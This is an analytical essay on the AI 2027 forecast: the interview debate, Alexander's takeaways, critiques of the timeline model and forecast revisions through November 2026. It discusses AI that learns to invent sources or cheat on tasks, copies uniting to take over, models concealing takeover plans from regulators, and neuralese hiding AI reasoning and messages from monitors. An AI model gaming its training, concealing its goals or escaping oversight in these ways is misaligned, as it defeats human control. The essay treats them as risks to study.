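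Patel said he could easily believe that the copies would agree, but he doubted they would know how to run something so large and strange. He thought it might take them five years to learn. Kokotajlo pointed out that at 50 times human speed, five years would give the AIs 250 years of experience, more than enough for "empires to rise and fall". The scenario allows six to eight months, which at that speed is 25 to 33 years. His reply is strong where the AIs learn by working with one another inside a data centre, but weaker where they have to wait for an experiment to finish, because thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait.

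### Misalignment and government control

Patel observed that models had become more reliable as they became more capable, and asked why the race ending assumes the reverse. Alexander distinguished between failures caused by the model's stupidity and failures caused by its trainers' stupidity. GPT-3 hedged when someone asked whether bugs were real because it had been trained to avoid taking sides on questions like whether God is real and, unlike GPT-4, it couldn't tell the difference. But if a company pays people to rate answers, and the raters reward citations without checking that the sources exist, the model learns to invent sources. More intelligence won't stop it, because the training rewards it for inventing them.

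Alexander expected failures of this second kind to get worse as companies train agents mainly to succeed at tasks, since cheating often helps. This answers Patel well, because it explains why the improvement so far might not continue. It doesn't show that the agents will want to take over, and Alexander himself wasn't sure they would. He thought something like "alignment by default" was possible, and put the chance of doom at about 20%, the lowest estimate on the team, while Kokotajlo put it at 70%. Alexander said the other 80% included many bad futures, such as rule by a small group.

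Patel also asked why a million AI copies would unite against humanity, given that theorists had often wrongly predicted that a class would unite. Alexander answered that groups do attack other groups, especially when one is far stronger and everyone can tell who belongs to which. Kokotajlo added that the attackers don't even need to be united. Halfway through conquering Mexico, Cortés had to go back to the coast and fight a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him, and he still won.

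Patel's objection to nationalising AI companies came from his own politics. He recalled that people around the forum LessWrong had taken Covid seriously early, but that some had also called for strict lockdowns they later thought were a mistake. He suspected that nationalisation would be the equivalent mistake for people worried about AI, because it would hand control to security officials who cared more about beating China than about safety, and would make China more likely to race.

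Alexander said that if AGI were coming in 2040, he would fall back on general views about governments and markets. With so little time, he thought it mattered more who was in charge, and company leaders had made "slightly better noises" about alignment than government leaders had. He saw little difference between an autocratic agency and an autocratic company. This addresses the first half of Patel's worry but not the second, that China might react to a government takeover whoever ran it.

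Kokotajlo had changed his mind about nationalisation more than once. He had opposed it when he trusted the companies more, and now leaned towards it without much confidence, because the government lacks expertise and the companies lack the right incentives. Patel then described how regulation could backfire. If a government punished companies whose models wrote about taking over, the companies would train the models not to write about it, but the models might still plan to take over. Kokotajlo said he had worried about the same example.

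All three agreed more about transparency. Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their models' goals and tell the public when AI had automated their research, and both guests wanted protection for whistleblowers. Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish safety cases, their arguments for why a system is safe, so that several hundred experts could check them instead of about ten. Alexander was less sure about publishing safety cases because he expected companies to write a public version that didn't reflect their real reasoning.

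### What Alexander took from the project

On 8 April Alexander published *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, which lists the ways working on the scenario had changed his mind. He presents them as his own opinions, which the rest of the team did not necessarily share.

Alexander expects AI hacking to alarm governments before AI-assisted biological weapons do, because models were improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Once AIs can hack well, he expects governments to feel great pressure to step in. He thinks this would be bad for people who want a pause, since nobody will want to fall behind China's automated hackers, but governments would have some rules in place by the time AIs could help make a biological weapon.

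In a software-only takeoff, AI becomes superintelligent before it has changed much outside the data centre. Sceptics expect shortages of computing power to slow research, and factories and regulations to slow change in the economy. If they are right about both, the process takes decades, as AI repeatedly improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to improve again.

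Alexander argues that a tenfold speed-up in algorithms would make AI as a whole improve about five times faster, even if computing power did not grow. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need computing power. Alexander partly agrees, but thinks many small gains would remain, such as having the same researchers think faster. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander expects these gains to compound into a takeoff of about a year. But the researchers were guessing about helpers they had never had, and "somewhat faster" is only modest support for a takeoff that quick.

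If takeoff is that fast, open models can't do much to keep the leaders in check. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open models one or two years behind the best private ones, about as long as the intelligence explosion would take. When the private models pass human level, the open ones will be only somewhat better than those of 2025. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek might also have to hold back releases until they could stop people from using the models to hack. The argument depends on the speed of takeoff, because a rival two years behind would still be a serious competitor if takeoff lasted ten years.

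The same short lead could make the period before superintelligence dangerous. Alexander compares it to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had nuclear weapons. If China expected to reach superintelligence three months after America, it might consider bombing American data centres. It might also make a deal, which Alexander regards as the best case.

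Alexander thinks the ending depends on whether companies keep communication between AIs readable. Neuralese would hide both a model's thoughts and its messages to other models. If companies keep to English, as in the slowdown ending, supervised AIs could work out good alignment methods before they had a chance to coordinate against anyone. He hopes real researchers considering neuralese will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in AI 2027. He allows for a luckier outcome, in which people also get simple AIs that can translate neuralese.

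Under the heading "Ten people on the inside", a phrase he took from a LessWrong post, Alexander argues that a one-year takeoff leaves no time for a mass movement or new laws. Safety would depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team, and how loudly its ordinary employees complained. He therefore opposes campaigns urging careful people to quit AI companies, and is tempted to tell them to join instead, unless they are so talented that they would greatly speed up the work. He warns that he has not checked this idea with experts. Kokotajlo's example also counts against it, since his influence on the debate came largely from publicly leaving OpenAI. Alexander does think that forcing companies to publish safety cases could bring in hundreds more readers, despite the doubts he had expressed to Patel.

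The team argued over whether to include superpersuasion, the ability to persuade people better than any human can, and ended up weakly predicting it. Alexander treats charisma as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others. Very few people are as charming as Bill Clinton, just as very few run as fast as Usain Bolt. If Clinton were near the limit of what is possible, many other talented people should be nearly as charming, but almost no one is. Alexander concludes that the limit is probably higher, and that the best human is only the best that a large population happened to produce. This is a reasonable argument that an AI could be more persuasive than Clinton, but it doesn't show by how much. Persuasion also has a limit that running lacks, because the listener can refuse to be persuaded.

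Alexander says he is sceptical about how quickly the scenario's superintelligences automate industry. The historical model for that speed is Willow Run, the bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money and government support, capable managers and experience of building factories. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that a superintelligence would have all of these too. Investors would rush to fund it, the government would support it out of fear of China, and OpenAI was already worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined.

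In the interview, Alexander argued that the wartime conversion of car factories to bomber production was full of silly mistakes, so a superintelligence might do the same job in a third of the time. Patel objected that a humanoid robot is much more complicated than a bomber. Alexander replied that today's car factories are also more advanced than Ford's were then. Kokotajlo asked when robots could keep an economy running without people, assuming superintelligence in early 2028, and Patel guessed around 2040. Kokotajlo said they agreed on how it would happen but differed over whether it would take one year or ten. Five days later, Alexander wrote that he doubted the one-year figure himself, though he had only "vague heuristics" to set against the forecasters' research.

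## How the forecast and Alexander's views have fared since publication

The year in the title of AI 2027 was its authors' modal year, and their medians were later. The median falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years or never. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

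Lifland told Filan that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication that median had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to the Astral Codex Ten launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and changing the text would have been annoying. Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. This fits with Alexander telling Patel there was a 20% chance of things going as fast as in the scenario.

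### The criticism of the timeline model

One of the website's supplements used a simulation to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simulation relied on the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of the longest coding task a model can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Some runs assumed that the horizon would grow exponentially, doubling at a steady rate, while others assumed superexponential growth, with each doubling quicker than the last.

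The superexponential assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in a little over four years, whether a model starts with a horizon of one second or one hour.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal, a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, criticised this curve as poorly justified. titotal also objected to the exponential version, the graphs and the model's omission of some variables, but described the team as open to criticism. Lifland checked the article for errors and had released an improved model eleven days before it appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood.

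Other readers mostly agreed with the substance of titotal's critique. *The practical value of flawed models* says its author had run the team's code with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious, and had still missed many of the problems. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal but says the critique sometimes demands too close a match with past data. The team replied that a flawed model was still worth publishing if it was the least bad one available, since it let people see the reasoning, criticise it and build on it.

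The team's later work supports titotal on several technical points. In February 2026, the team acknowledged an error in a graph it had shared. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They said that nobody knew what horizon would amount to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon would, and that people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend was.

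This did less harm to the forecast than to the model, because the authors had not taken their dates directly from it. The simulation gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. But this means the dates depended more on personal judgement than a reader of the supplement might have guessed.

### Readers, storytelling and fame

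In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say that millions of people have read AI 2027, including Vice President JD Vance. They mention Vance only in passing, and having read the scenario doesn't mean he agreed with it.

Because the story has so many readers, it matters whether it persuades them for good reasons. A detailed story often feels more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true as written. Lifland accepted this trade-off in his interview with Filan, but thought it valuable to work out specific possibilities even when each is unlikely. Alexander's fame adds to the problem, because readers who had trusted his blog for years might extend that trust to a forecast that other people had made.

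In the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, someone who had been involved in many of the project's choices responded to the worry about persuasion. The commenter, who admitted to being biased, said the team had tried to make something that would be compelling only if its claims were true. The scenario's dates and numbers support this defence because anyone can check them later, but the way people misread the scenario counts against it. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project had to add a note to the front page saying that 2027 was only the modal year. Two months later, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were still correcting misunderstandings after news coverage of their revised dates.

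### Later dates, then earlier ones

Those revised dates came with a new forecasting model, which the team released at the end of 2025. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was late 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and made Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. Both forecasts were for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the scenario's superhuman coder.

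In August the team added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI help. The team assumed that the extra speed from AI, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The extra speed would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028.

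The resulting date depends heavily on the starting uplift. Lifland and colleagues cite an uplift of 4 from a survey of Anthropic staff and one of 1.04 to 1.2 from a METR study, though METR thought its own figures were too low. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a date of about September 2027, and 1.2 gives about May 2029.

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared the scenario with events. They estimated a pace of progress for each numerical prediction for 2025, where 100% means reality was keeping up with the scenario and 50% means it was moving half as fast. Averages over categories of predictions were between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averages over individual predictions were higher, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered these a worse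 guide. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

AI 2027 came out in early April 2025, and in the grading, the takeoff spans all of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would instead happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and with that adjustment their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

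In July 2026 they added a note that newer data pointed to a pace of about 75%. By the same calculation, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. The August update gave a range of 70–90% but also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. Since SWE-bench had been one of the slowest items, part of the apparent improvement may come from dropping those predictions.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centre construction, while AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as the team had predicted. A member of the team replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the plot of AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up research, and in August that speed-up was still well below the prediction, partly because the team had lowered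 its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the story.

Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had greatly underestimated it. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI 2027 and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

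### The story against events in 2026

The scenario's account of early 2026, when coding agents take off, held up well. Its account of mid-2026 did worse, mainly because of China. This table combines results from both gradings:

| Subject | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
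| China pools its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| China's share of computing power | 12% | Still a reasonable estimate |
| Chinese models' lag behind the best American ones | About six months | About four months on one index |
| Security at the leading company | Good enough to stop criminal hackers and rogue employees | Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against their own AI agents |

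In the scenario, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026, an average of $8.75 billion a quarter. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, or $5 billion a quarter, so the company had to grow quickly to match the scenario. The team's reply to Second Thoughts suggests that the leading companies were growing fast enough, since their revenue was by then above the prediction.

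Alexander expected AI hacking to cause alarm before AI-assisted biological weapons did, and this has also held up fairly well. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. But Alexander had predicted that governments would feel pressure to step in, and in this case a company acted first.

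He was further off about open models, which he expected to trail the best private ones by one or two years. The best open models are now Chinese, and on the index China lags by only about four months. Lifland and colleagues think the index understates the gap, because a four-month lag would mean that China already had a model as good as Mythos Preview, which they doubted. Even so, Alexander's argument that open models would arrive too late to keep the leaders in check now depends on a faster takeoff than it did in 2025.

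### The November 2026 update

In November the research speed-up became the team's main reason to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, though it had been one of the weak points in the grading. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster, a level reached five months earlier than in AI 2027. Three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

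The update says a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down, and all its authors now share this view. At that level, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. In the scenario, Agent-4 reaches a similar level in September 2027. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

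Kokotajlo's forecasts have therefore returned almost to where they started, although the milestones differ and are only roughly comparable:

| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |
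| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

The team tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When it kept only the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. When the runs also had to match a lower estimate for May 2026, the dates became later again. The results of these methods differ by more than a year. A single report about one company influenced all the authors more than anything else. They published quickly because they thought it was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

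In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He wondered why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. He also reported that Patel, who had pressed Kokotajlo and Alexander hard about bottlenecks, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

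If the new forecast is right, the simulation that titotal criticised gave too late a date for a superhuman coder, December 2028. In August, Lifland still thought that date was too early. Even an accurate date wouldn't show that the reasoning behind the curve was sound, since a poorly justified model can still produce a nearly correct date.

### Alexander's opinions in 2026

After the launch Alexander wrote about AI both on his own blog and on the AI Futures Project's. He set out his views most fully in June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, after someone had misinterpreted them. There he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives separate estimates for what happens afterwards:

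| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| AI is smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | Within 1 year of AGI | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
| AI could achieve a century of technological progress in a year | Within 2 years of AGI | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
| Humans can no longer stop an AI that wants to eliminate them | Within 3 years of AGI | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |

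He also expects that AI will not do even half of knowledge-work jobs until about ten years after AGI. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and explosive economic growth begins in the late 2030s.

Alexander says he hasn't changed his mind since AI 2027, because his dates were always later than those of most of the team. This is mostly fair, although his date of 2034 is a little later than the "early 2030s" he mentioned at launch. His view of takeoff seems to have shifted more. In April 2025 he argued that many small gains would add up to a takeoff of about a year despite limited computing power. In June 2026 he sided with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, partly because he couldn't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power wouldn't slow research. He gave these views before the November update, which brought Lifland's dates forward as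 well.

Alexander still puts the chance that AI will want to eliminate humanity at 20%, and he thinks it would be 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encouraged. If humanity survives, he sees a 30% chance that its potential is permanently limited, for example by a regime with terrible values. Together these estimates imply about a 44% chance of a very bad outcome (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30).

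Alexander has become more hopeful about a pause. In 2025 he thought a fast takeoff would leave no time for a mass movement. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause while humans can still stop AI, and says he supports campaigning for one "nervously but committedly". He considered lowering his 20% estimate to about 12% as a result, but decided against it because pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and because much of their effect is to postpone the danger.

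### AI 2040: Plan A

The team published its own proposal for a slowdown a month later. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The team estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, so the countries have to complete the plan before then. In the mid-2030s they pause development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use these AIs to study alignment. Because the AIs might be misaligned, the countries keep them in heavily guarded data centres and have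 other AIs monitor everything they do.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

The byline of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* lists Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that the text includes some of his writing, though somewhat less than AI 2027 did, and that he was left off the byline because this gave him more freedom to discuss the plan without causing bad publicity for the team. He also says he "did a lot of writing for AI 2027", which fits Lifland's account of his role better than his own modest description at launch.

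Alexander writes that he had been close to despair for a year or two, because an uncontrolled intelligence explosion looked disastrous but stopping technological progress has usually been a terrible idea. He likes Plan A because its slow path would still bring enormous growth and, he hopes, a cure for cancer by 2035.
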